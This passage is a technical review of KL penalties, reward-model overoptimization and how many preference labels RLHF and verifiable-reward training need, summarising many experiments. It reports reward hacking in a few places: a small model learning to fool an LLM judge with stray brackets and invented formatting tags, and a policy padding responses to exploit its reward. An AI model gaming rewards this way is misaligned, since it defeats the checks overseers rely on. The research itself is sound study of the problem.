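Recent work on mathematics and programming uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks each answer, so training needs no reward model. *DAPO* (2025), an RLVR recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, omits the KL penalty on the grounds that the intended behavior, reasoning at length, can take a model far from where it started. Accuracy on a 2024 math competition rose from near zero to 50%. The ablations cover several other changes but not this one, so it is unclear how much a penalty would have lowered accuracy.

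The recipe still limits individual updates. It stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond 1.28 times its value under the policy that generated the sample. This limit moves with the policy, so many small updates can still take the model far from where it started.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested the penalty on grade-school math problems. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that started at 37.5% accuracy. With a rule-based check of the answers, accuracy reached 72.9% without a penalty and 72.4% with one. When another language model judged the answers, accuracy fell to 1.9% without a penalty and rose to 55.5% with one. The judge could see the correct answer, but the model trained without a penalty still learned to fool it. In a smaller model trained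 the same way, the methods included stray brackets and invented formatting tags.

With the rule-based check, the penalty made almost no difference to the larger model, but it reduced the smaller one's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. So a penalty can lower a model's accuracy when the reward is reliable, though it can also prevent a collapse when the reward is unreliable. A reward model fitted to human comparisons is closer to the unreliable judge than to the rule-based check.

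A model trained without the penalty may still stay close to where it started. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on example answers and found that, among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find ones with a low KL divergence from the starting model. The distance that matters for C is from the starting model to the nearest acceptable policy, and ordinary training may find a policy near that policy without an explicit limit.

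Other developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a very small penalty, β = 0.0001, and found that the KL term could still dominate the objective and slow learning. They reset the reference policy and the optimizer's state when progress stalled or validation scores dropped. Average scores rose by 14.7% on math and 54.8% on logic puzzles, though part of the gain on puzzles came from learning the required answer format. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a moving reference policy, to keep a model from losing its ability to reason while it learns to give shorter answers.

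The formula for the best penalized policy shows how resets let a model move further from where it started. Each round multiplies a response's probability by exp(reward/β), so if training solves each round exactly, k rounds give the same result as one round with penalty strength β/k. Ackermann and colleagues derive this in their paper's appendix. With β = 0.5, a one-in-a-million response whose reward is 1 higher than the alternatives' stays below 0.001% after one round but rises above 50% after seven. For the same reason, resets do not avoid the slow rate. If the reward model stays the same, its errors affect the final policy as much as they would with a penalty strength of β/k.

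In practice the equivalence is only approximate. On Reddit summaries, Ackermann and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model to stand in for people. After 1,200 training steps, a model trained with β = 0.3 and regular resets had about the same proxy reward as one trained with β = 0.06 and no resets, but a clearly higher gold reward. Resets raised the win rate against the dataset's own summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% for one model, and improved two of the other three. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the improvement to longer training within each round, which seems to produce policies that the reward model scores more accurately. But on a set of general instructions, resets helped one model slightly and made two others worse.

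### Does such training go beyond the starting model?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more consistent on problems they could already solve occasionally. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), an influential earlier study found that standard RLVR often raises pass@1 but not pass@k for large k, which it sometimes lowers.

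Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, so that with 256 attempts it has a 92% chance of solving each one. If training raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, average pass@1 rises from 1% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces such losses mainly to problems that the starting model solves unreliably, but often enough for repeated attempts to succeed. Training a model to reach the intended behavior on some prompts can therefore make it lose rare but correct behavior on others.

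*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues the opposite, with theory and experiments in which a model learns simple sub-tasks it can already sometimes solve, then combines them into solutions the starting model did not produce. Suppose a problem takes three steps, and the model gets each right 1% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in a million attempts, so training on the whole problem would rarely have anything to reward. If training on the separate steps raises each to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 73% of the time. That covers most of the 13.8 nats without the model first having to sample a complete solution.

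*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reaches the compatible conclusion that problems with no correct samples provide no learning signal, so training needs some outside structure, such as a sequence of easier problems, to make progress on them. The two sides may disagree less than it seems, because reweighting complete responses favors what the starting model already does, but a well-chosen series of tasks can make behavior far from the starting model's common enough to reinforce.

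Only part of this evidence applies to human feedback. It shows that useful behavior can lie far from the starting model and that a fixed reference policy can limit training. However, an automatic check is as accurate on unfamiliar answers as on familiar ones, so moving away from π0 does not make the reward less reliable. A reward model fitted to comparisons may be less accurate on unfamiliar answers. Checked answers also have a built-in margin between right and wrong, so they resemble the problems in Kang's theorem more than a choice between two decent summaries. People could also break a task into easier stages, but each stage might need its own comparisons, whereas a program can easily check millions of extra answers. None of these experiments varied the number of human labels, so they cannot show how quickly the number needed grows with C.

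## What do experiments show when labels and distance vary together?

To find out how the number of labels needed grows with distance, researchers have to vary both and score the resulting policies by true reward. This would take a huge number of human judgments, so most experiments use a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label the comparisons and score the policies.

### A gold model in place of people

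In 2022, Gao and colleagues introduced the setup that later experiments followed. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point.

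The gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Two formulas described the gain over the starting policy, where K is the KL divergence in nats and a and b are constants fitted to each proxy:

best-of-n sampling: gain = √K · (a − b · √K)

reinforcement learning: gain = √K · (a − b · log √K)

In the best-of-n formula, a sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and b sets how soon the proxy's errors outweigh that rise. The gain peaks at √K = a/(2b), where it is half what the initial trend would have given. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25, at 6.25 nats. Halving b moves the peak to 25 nats and doubles the gain to 2.5. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at K = 0, so it cannot be right for very small movements.

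A developer who knew how a and b depend on the number of comparisons could calculate how far to let the policy move. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. But while a and b changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, they did not follow a clean law as the number of comparisons grew.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing. Random guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and going over the same 2,000 four times reduced it only to 0.684. With 8,000 different comparisons the loss was 0.655, so the small proxies needed more data, not more training steps. Larger proxies did not need much less data to pass this threshold, though Gao and colleagues mention other internal results that contradicted this.

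The threshold depends on the task and the models. When Ackermann and colleagues trained reward models on general instructions, 43,008 comparisons were enough for a model with 3 billion parameters but too few for models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion, so they doubled the number for those.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate how much collecting fresh comparisons during training would help. If a and b stay the same from round to round and each round covers an equal share of √K, splitting training into k rounds adds b · √K · log k to the gain. Going from two rounds to four therefore adds as much as going from one to two, but needs twice as many new labels.

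Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each round collected preferences on 1,000 instructions, using responses from the latest policy. Training then restarted from the original policy with a new reward model. After one round, the gold score dropped sharply beyond about 200 nats and became negative. After four rounds, it stayed positive, even when the reward model was trained on only the newest data.

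Pooling the data from all four rounds worked better still, especially between 50 and 200 nats. It also beat a sample drawn from all four rounds but only as large as one round's data, so the number of comparisons mattered as well as how recent they were. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

### Does a penalty do more than early stopping?

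Gao and colleagues left the KL penalty out of nearly all their reinforcement learning runs. When they varied it, it affected the gold score much as early stopping does. At a given distance, the penalized runs had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores. So in this experiment, the penalty did not produce a higher gold score from a fixed set of labels than early stopping did.

The runs without a penalty were still partly restrained, because their training algorithm, PPO, limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version. This also slows the policy's movement away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues did not know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

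In an online discussion of the paper, Gao and colleagues said they were less confident in this result than in their other findings. It had appeared again in other environments, but not under some other training settings. They had seen only that the curves of gold score against distance overlap, and had not checked whether the penalized and early-stopped policies behave alike.

A reader pointed out that the policies must differ, since their proxy scores do. The reader also argued that the equivalence should not hold for a large proxy trained on plenty of data. Such a proxy would closely match the gold model, so a method that gains more proxy reward per nat should also gain more gold reward per nat. Gao and colleagues suspected that the penalized runs exploited the proxy more because they trained for more steps, an effect that might disappear with a good enough proxy. *Conditioning Predictive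 Models* (2023) adds that stopping at a chosen KL divergence is an implicit form of KL regularization. On that reading, the experiment compares two ways of limiting movement, so it does not show that limits are useless.

More recent experiments suggest that how a developer limits movement does matter. Ackermann and colleagues trained models on a set of general instructions and found that a penalty helped even when they stopped all runs early. It raised win rates from 12.8% to 16.9% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, from 21.7% to 27.6% for one with 1.5 billion, and from 44.2% to 52.8% for one with 3 billion. They picked the best of two to five penalty strengths for each model, which favors the penalized runs somewhat, and they did not compare the models at equal distances. They did plot gold score against distance for Reddit summaries. There, regularly resetting the reference policy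 gave a higher gold score at the same KL divergence from the original model than any fixed penalty they tried, so distance alone does not determine the gold score.

None of these methods corrects the proxy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that restricting optimization to a smaller region still means maximizing a wrong reward, and that improving the reward is the more direct remedy. Collecting more comparisons is one way to improve it.

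### Methods without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO and similar methods overoptimize even though they have no separate proxy reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, with seven penalty strengths each. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against the dataset's own.

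Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with win rate in place of gold score, and had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of KL divergence, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The win rate of the largest model trained with IPO declined little or not at all.

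With DPO, a model that learns from more comparisons usually also moves further from the reference policy. Under weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after training on only a quarter of the dataset and got worse as they trained on the rest. Because they were also moving further away during that training, the decline does not show that the remaining labels were harmful in themselves. Separating the effect of more labels from the effect of distance would require comparing datasets of different sizes at the same KL divergence, and Rafailov and colleagues did not vary the size of the dataset.

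Like Song and colleagues, they trace the problem to DPO's loss, which can be low even for a policy that mostly gives responses nobody has compared. More comparisons rule out some of these bad policies, but there are far too many possible responses for people to compare them all.

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimization. But when Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO models of the same size, they found that a model's accuracy at predicting preferences was almost unrelated to its win rate. Developers who use DPO therefore can't rely on prediction accuracy alone to judge whether they have enough labels.

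### A law for labels and distance together

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed the law that the 2022 experiments lacked. It extends their cap on what a policy can gain from a given number of comparisons when every response has its own independent reward and a fraction p of responses suits any given prompt. The rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, the learner has M comparisons, and the policy may now move at most K nats from a starting policy that does not depend on the rewards. (M replaces the n of earlier formulas here, to avoid confusion with best-of-n.) They prove that

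gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

so the gain is at most of order √min{K, log M}, and whichever of distance and data runs out first sets the limit.

The proof derives the two limits separately. The limit from distance, σ√(2K), comes from the same inequality as the s√(2K) bound on exaggeration. The limit from data comes from counting the compared responses that suit the prompt, and there are at most about 2pM of them. If nobody has compared a response, the learner's best guess is that it is average, so choosing it gains nothing on average. The policy therefore can't do better than picking the best of the 2pM compared responses, even with access to their exact rewards. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 · log N) above the mean.

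Because the logarithm grows slowly, extra comparisons soon add little. With p = 1, the best response is at most 3.8σ above average in 600 comparisons (1,200 responses) and at most 5.2σ above average in 300,000 comparisons (600,000 responses).

Aouad and colleagues also describe a procedure that comes close to the bound. With M comparisons, it fully ranks about √(2M) responses by comparing every pair once, so 300,000 comparisons cover 774 responses. To stay within K nats, the policy draws about e^K of the suitable responses at random and returns the best one. When the amount of data limits the gain more than K does, the gain approaches σ · √(2 · log(p√(2M))). Since log √(2M) is half of log(2M), this is about 71% of the upper bound for large M. The procedure also works if labels are random as the Bradley–Terry model describes. It then ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win, and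 the errors average out as the number of responses grows.

### Testing the law

The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The researchers sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and formed 300 pairs per prompt. The smallest training set had 600 comparisons on 2 prompts, and the largest had 300,000 comparisons on all 1,000. Because the number of prompts grew with the number of comparisons, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

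They tested each proxy on 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each. They selected the response the proxy scored highest out of n, for values of n up to 8,192 (a distance of about 8 nats), and recorded the highest average gold reward. They then tested which function of M best described how this peak grew. In a second version, they reweighted the responses by exp(proxy reward/β), which approximates the best penalized policy without any training.

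Some runs used noisy labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry formula instead of the exact ones, which changed about a third of the labels. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each function explains. The first three rows use best-of-n and the last uses reweighting.

| Proxy size and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
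| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Growth in proportion to log M or √log M fitted much better than growth in proportion to M or √M. Choosing between the two logarithmic functions is harder. For the smallest proxy, they were statistically indistinguishable, and log M fitted the noisy labels slightly better. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, √log M fitted significantly better.

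Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, it is hard to tell a curve that follows log M from one that follows its square root. Log M only doubles over that range, from 6.4 to 12.6, so its square root plotted against log M is nearly a straight line. If the two curves start and end at the same points, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise.

Because the fits also allow any starting level and any slope, they test the shape of the curve, but not the size of the gain or the factor by which it grows. In the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the gold rewards were not exactly normal and had a longer tail on the bad side. The law still fitted well, which suggests that it does not depend on rewards being exactly normal.

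### Setting a KL budget from the number of labels

The law gives a rule for the KL budget, K ≈ log(pM). With a smaller budget, the policy cannot make full use of the comparisons, and with a larger one it risks overoptimization. The theorem itself implies only that the extra distance is useless. This is because it assumes a proxy that scores each response by its expected reward given the comparisons, and optimizing such a proxy further never lowers the true reward on average. Overoptimization is a risk in practice because real proxies have errors that the policy can exploit.

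If p = 1, the rule becomes K ≈ log M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons then raises the supported K by log 500, or about 6.2 nats. The predicted gain, σ√(2K), grows by a factor of √(12.6/6.4), or about 1.4. The table shows this case next to one with p = 0.01, where only 1% of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt.

| Comparisons | Budget if p = 1 (nats) | Predicted gain | Budget if p = 0.01 (nats) | Predicted gain |
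|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6.4 | 3.6σ | 1.8 | 1.9σ |
| 6,000 | 8.7 | 4.2σ | 4.1 | 2.9σ |
| 60,000 | 11.0 | 4.7σ | 6.4 | 3.6σ |
| 300,000 | 12.6 | 5.0σ | 8.0 | 4.0σ |

Each tenfold increase in comparisons adds 2.3 nats to the budget regardless of p, but the total budget depends strongly on p, which developers can't measure directly.

The experiments suggest that p = 1 may be too optimistic. Best-of-n went no further than 8 nats, and the gain kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons. With p = 1, about 3,000 comparisons are enough to support that distance, so the gain should have stopped rising there because distance had become the tighter limit. If the law explains the continued growth, p must be about 1% or less.

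The rule also assumes that all of the policy's KL divergence goes toward better responses, which is nearly true of best-of-n. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement. Wolf and colleagues found that extra comparisons were most useful between 50 and 200 nats, though their largest dataset had only about 4,000 comparisons, for which log M is 8.3. A developer who capped a reinforcement learning run at 8 nats because of this rule would probably stop much too early. The rule is more useful for estimating how the cap should change as labels accumulate than for setting its exact value.

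### Linear or exponential growth?

The number of comparisons grows like e^K under the rule K ≈ log(pM), but is proportional to K under the illustrative formula n ≈ 2dK/ε². Raising K from 4 to 8 nats multiplies the number of comparisons by about 55 under the exponential rule and by 2 under the linear one.

The two estimates differ in how much one comparison reveals about other responses. In the linear formula, the number of parameters, d, is fixed, so each comparison improves the estimated scores of every response, including rare ones. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, each comparison improves only the estimated scores of the responses compared. A policy that moves K nats can pick out responses as rare as one in e^K, so people must compare about e^K responses. In effect, every response has its own parameter, so the formula's d grows like e^K and the linear estimate becomes exponential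 too.

The evidence on the assumptions favors generalization. Nobody had compared any responses to the prompts in the test set of Aouad and colleagues, yet the proxies gained more with every increase in data. They would have gained nothing if rewards were unrelated, so they must have learned something that carries over from one prompt to another.

The returns to extra labels still diminished almost as if the responses were unrelated. Under the linear formula, the budget K can grow in proportion to M for a fixed permitted error. The gain grows with √K, so it would grow like √M, but that curve fits poorly.

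However, Aouad and colleagues chose n by the highest gold score, not by a permitted error, and in that case a reward model that generalizes leads to a different curve. Suppose its errors are normal and independent of the true reward, and their variance is σ² · c/M for some constant c. The gain at K nats is then

σ√(2K) / √(1 + c/M)

which levels off once M is much larger than c. With c = 10,000, ten points spaced as in the experiment fit √log M with an R² of 0.97. That is worse than the fit for the smallest proxy but about the same as for the largest. Aouad and colleagues did not test a curve that levels off, so their results do not rule it out. With several million comparisons the difference would be easier to see, since at a fixed distance this curve would be almost flat by then.

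Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a logarithm describes the returns better than the linear rule does, even though the assumption used to derive it is too pessimistic. If the exponential rule holds, a policy held to 4 nats needs about 55 times fewer comparisons than one allowed 8 nats, and its predicted gain is still 71% as large. Limiting movement also saves labels when the developer wants a fixed share of the possible gain, whereas the linear formula gives no saving in that case. But this only helps developers who can accept the smaller gain, because a 4-nat budget cannot fully reach a behavior 8 nats away with any number of labels.

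None of these comparisons came from people. The noisy labels had random errors, but people also make systematic ones, such as preferring answers that merely look right. Collecting more labels of the same kind does not average out systematic errors. Most of the evidence from human labels is about reward models, not the policies trained on them. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons and found that accuracy on held-out comparisons rose by about 1.1% with each doubling of the data, which is also logarithmic growth. Doubling the model size added about 1.8%.

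A reward model that is accurate on comparisons similar to its training data may be less accurate on unfamiliar responses. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) examined four preference datasets with 30,000 to 200,000 examples and also tested the reward models on RewardBench, a broader benchmark that can include tasks unlike the training data. Training on more of a dataset often did not improve performance on RewardBench and sometimes made it worse.

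## How much of the saving seen in practice comes from the limit?

Developers have aligned capable language models with surprisingly little human feedback, which theorists take as a sign that the KL penalty saves data. In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao and colleagues note that several leading open-source chatbots needed fewer than 100,000 samples. But they compare these chatbots with traditional deep reinforcement learning systems, such as the 2016 Go program AlphaGo, rather than with the same models trained without the penalty. In some of their examples, most of the feedback also didn't come from people. The chatbot Zephyr learned from GPT-4's ratings, and DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason mainly from automatic checks of its answers.

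### Label counts in published projects

Four well-known projects all used a KL penalty but collected very different amounts of feedback. InstructGPT's labelers ranked several responses to each prompt.

| Project | Human feedback for the reward model |
|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | At most 60,000 choices of the best of four responses |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 64,832 comparisons |
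| InstructGPT, 2022 | Rankings of 4 to 9 responses to about 33,000 prompts |
| Llama 2, 2023 | About 1.4 million comparisons |

InstructGPT's rankings contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, since a ranking of four responses contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. Pairs from the same ranking are not independent, though. Meta collected over 20 times as many comparisons as Stiennon and colleagues and reported that its reward models were still improving. We can't tell from the number of labels each team collected how many it needed, or how many more it would have needed without the penalty.

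More recent experiments often use similar amounts of data, but the feedback comes from AI models instead of people. For example, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used 40,000 prompts to compare penalty strengths.

### Other reasons why few labels can be enough

The most obvious alternative explanation is pretraining. A starting model that already tends to give good responses needs feedback mainly where it is wrong.

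Suppose each prompt has two possible responses, and people prefer the better one 73% of the time. The starting model gives the better response nine times out of ten on 90% of prompts, and the worse one nine times out of ten on the other 10%. A learner that ignores the starting model and takes a majority vote needs 11 comparisons per prompt to pick the better response on 95% of prompts. A learner that keeps the starting model's more likely response unless that response loses by at least three votes needs 7. To pick the better response on 90% of prompts, the first learner needs 7 comparisons per prompt and the second needs none.

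A KL penalty can produce the second learner's rule, because the best penalized policy adds the estimated reward gap, divided by β, to the starting model's log-odds. The right β in this example is roughly 2/n, where n is the number of comparisons per prompt. The penalty preserves the starting model's information about which response is better, so it saves feedback only if the starting model has such information. If the starting model gave both responses equally often, the penalty would never change which response the learner ranked first.

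A larger reward model can also reduce the need for the penalty. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that weakening the penalty greatly reduced overall performance with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, while a 70-billion-parameter reward model was more robust and did better at a weaker penalty.

Label quality also affects how tight the limit should be. In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), a model judged its own answers, which produced noisy preference pairs. Training on them with DPO at the standard β of 0.1 gave 5.06% accuracy on the first attempt. The best setting used β = 5 and gave 13.56%, still less than ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. *β-DPO* (2024) also found that the best β depended on the quality of the preference pairs. A project with careful labelers may need fewer comparisons simply because its labels are better.

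Some targets are also easy because the starting model is already close to them. For example, making the model reliably polite and well organized probably moves it far less than teaching it a behavior it initially produces about one time in a million.

Even the fast rate does not require a penalty. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) assumes that there is a target policy, π\*, and that people tend to prefer responses it gives more often:

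P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = π\*(y₁)^γ / (π\*(y₁)^γ + π\*(y₂)^γ)

The number γ sets how strongly people's choices reflect the target's probabilities. With β set to zero throughout, fitting a policy directly to n comparisons then gives a KL error proportional to 1/n. The proof assumes good coverage and a bound on how much the target's log-probabilities can vary.

This assumption is the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward of γ · log π\*. The target is therefore the best penalized policy for that reward when β = γ and the reference policy gives every response the same probability. So the fast rate comes from aiming at a distribution that spreads its probability over many responses, and it doesn't require the learner to stay close to a pretrained model.

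### A tenfold saving with fresh feedback

Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured a large saving directly in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They fine-tuned a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. They simulated the human choices with a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, drawing each choice at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

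The researchers used 200,000 prompts for training, with one choice per prompt. They measured each policy's win rate against the starting model on 1,000 other prompts, with the same simulator as judge. They compared four algorithms:

- **Offline RLHF** collects every choice on the starting model's responses, fits a reward model and then trains the policy.
- **Periodic RLHF** collects new choices on the latest policy's responses every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices. Each time, it retrains the reward model and the policy from their initial parameters, using all the choices so far.
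- **Online RLHF** updates both models after every batch of 64 choices.
- **Information-directed exploration** adds a way of choosing which responses to compare. It samples 16 responses to each prompt and scores them with 100 small networks attached to the reward model. It then asks about the pair for which the networks' predicted preferences vary most.

In one example, a prompt asks whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative. The exploring algorithm compares the answers "positive" and "Neutral". Comparing "Positive" with "Positive sentiment" would provide almost no information.

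With fewer than 20,000 choices, information-directed exploration matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Periodic and online RLHF also did much better than offline RLHF.

Other tests suggest what made online training work. When Asghari and colleagues updated the policy directly from choices, without a reward model, it did only somewhat better than offline RLHF. Their training signal is the predicted probability that a response beats its rival, minus one half, plus a small positive number they call the "affirmative nudge". Without the nudge, online training improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and going back to an earlier version of the policy avoided it, but both gave worse results than the nudge. The exploring algorithm's reward model had a more complex final stage, but giving the other algorithms such a stage didn't help them.

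Asghari and colleagues also project that 1 million choices with exploration would match 1 billion with offline RLHF. They fitted this curve to the win rates of each algorithm:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of choices, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each algorithm. The thousandfold saving is much less certain than the tenfold one. Because there were only 200,000 training prompts, the projection extends the exploration curve at least 5 times beyond the data and the offline curve at least 5,000 times. It also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%. If the win rate for offline RLHF levelled off below 100%, even a billion choices might not be enough. If the win rate for exploration did so, the saving would be smaller.

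### A limit that moves with the policy

All four algorithms include a KL penalty, so its presence cannot explain the difference between them. The published comparisons do not vary the penalty's strength. The penalty pulls the policy towards a moving average of the policy's own recent parameters rather than holding it near its starting point.

Suppose that at each update the anchor keeps 99% of its old value and takes 1% from the current policy. If the policy's parameters move at a steady pace, the anchor trails the policy by 99 updates. After 3,000 updates, the policy may be far from where it started, but the penalty depends only on its distance from the anchor. A moving anchor therefore limits how fast the policy moves but, unlike a fixed anchor, not how far it can go from its starting point.

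A reward model can exaggerate a policy's improvement by at most s√(2K), where K is the policy's divergence from the model whose responses people compared. If all the comparisons come from the starting model and the policy moves 18 nats from it, the bound is 6s. If recent comparisons come from a policy only half a nat away, the bound is s, with s now measuring the reward model's errors on that recent policy's responses. Collecting labels during training can therefore keep K small without keeping the model near its starting point. The theorems on logarithmic regret similarly assume that people label responses from the current policy.

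A slow-moving policy might still help, because it gives the reward model time to catch up. To test this, researchers would have to vary the strength of the moving penalty and keep the feedback schedule fixed.

The moving anchor may also put offline RLHF at a disadvantage, because it lets the policy drift away from the starting model, where all the offline comparisons come from. A fixed anchor might have made the offline baseline stronger and the saving smaller. However, Asghari and colleagues kept the offline version with the highest win rate on a separate set of 1,000 prompts, which works like early stopping and probably prevented the worst overoptimization.

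### Staying close to two models at once

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, combined a fixed anchor with a moving one. Their penalty measures the new policy's divergence from both the starting model, π0, and the current policy, πt:

β · [α · KL(π‖π0) + (1 − α) · KL(π‖πt)]

They prove that this is equivalent to a penalty towards a single anchor proportional to π0^α · πt^(1−α). With α = 1 the anchor is the starting model, and with α = 0 it is the current policy.

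Their formula for the best policy at each update also shows how far the policy can eventually move. If training solves every update exactly and the rewards stay the same, the first update changes a response's log-probability relative to π0 by reward/β, apart from a constant. Each later update multiplies the accumulated change by 1 − α and adds another reward/β. The total approaches reward/(αβ), the same change a fixed penalty of strength αβ would give. In their main experiments α was 0.1 and β was 0.05, so the effective penalty would start at 0.05 and fall towards 0.005. These values are only approximate in practice because they rescale the rewards in each batch.

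The double penalty improved results in a fairly direct comparison. On a helpfulness test, standard PPO beat the starting model 80.87% of the time. PPO with the double penalty beat it 88.40% of the time, or 90.37% when it also kept PPO's usual limit on each update.

The researchers then built a simpler algorithm, DAR, which trains the policy to imitate its own better responses. Across summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness, DAR beat the starting model 92.42% of the time on average, compared with 85.15% for GRPO, the strongest established method. Most of the difference came from summarization, where DAR won 98.27% of the time and GRPO 83.03%. On harmlessness they were almost equal, at 85.84% and 85.50%.

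DAR also needed half as many annotations as online versions of DPO and similar methods. He et al. attribute this to DAR's use of rewards instead of comparisons, not to its double penalty. An AI model did the annotation, scoring individual responses for DAR and choosing between pairs for the other methods. The learning rates and training schedules also differed, so this saving is weak evidence of how many human comparisons a limit on movement would save.

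Their plot of reward against KL divergence also doesn't establish how far DAR moved the model, because they measured DAR's divergence from its interpolated anchor, which follows the policy, but measured the other methods' divergence from the fixed starting model.

Some pull towards the starting model was useful. Reducing α improved the policy until α reached zero. At that point the model exploited the reward by writing needlessly long responses, and 8% of them never ended properly. A weak fixed anchor seems to have prevented this failure while still letting the model's behavior change a lot.

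### Tests that vary the penalty and the amount of data

Researchers need to vary both the penalty's strength and the number of comparisons to find out whether the penalty itself saves labels. A higher score with the same labels doesn't show how many extra labels would have produced the same improvement without the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues found that a penalty raised win rates by 4 to 9 percentage points, but converting that gain into saved comparisons would require results for several dataset sizes.

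*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* varied both in simulations, repeating each run ten times. But it scored each policy on the penalized goal for its own β, so a stronger penalty changed the target as well as the learning. The results support the theorem about the penalized goal, but they do not measure how many comparisons it takes to reach the intended behavior.

*Beyond RLHF* used the same target policy for every β. Its toy problem had ten contexts and ten possible tokens, with random starting and target policies. For each number of comparisons, the researchers tried a wide range of β and plotted only the best result, so we can't tell from the plot how many comparisons that β saved over the others. The error of standard RLHF levelled off above zero. More comparisons cannot remove this error, because even with a perfect reward model, the best policy under standard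 RLHF is proportional to π0 · π\*^(γ/β), which generally differs from π\* for every β unless π0 treats all responses equally.

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) varied both the size of the preference dataset and the strength of a limit on how far training moves the model, but in separate experiments on simulated robots.

Studies of DPO and related methods conflict on how strong the penalty, β, should be. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) found that too large a β hurt both methods and that 0.1 worked well across several models and tasks. In the 40,000-prompt experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, which used an online version of DPO, reducing β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1122 on an Elo scale. On the standard chess scale, that difference means winning about 99% of the time. The best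 value was the smallest tested, so an even weaker penalty might have done better.

*Less is More* (2025) reports that a smaller β, which weakens the penalty, can make DPO more data-efficient. If a stronger penalty saved labels, one would expect the opposite. But small values also caused problems. With β = 0.01 and 6,000 selected pairs, the models answered most questions normally but sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text. In one run, the gap between preferred and rejected responses widened, as intended, but the log-probability of the preferred responses also fell, from −400 to −1400, while that of the rejected ones fell from −600 to −4600.

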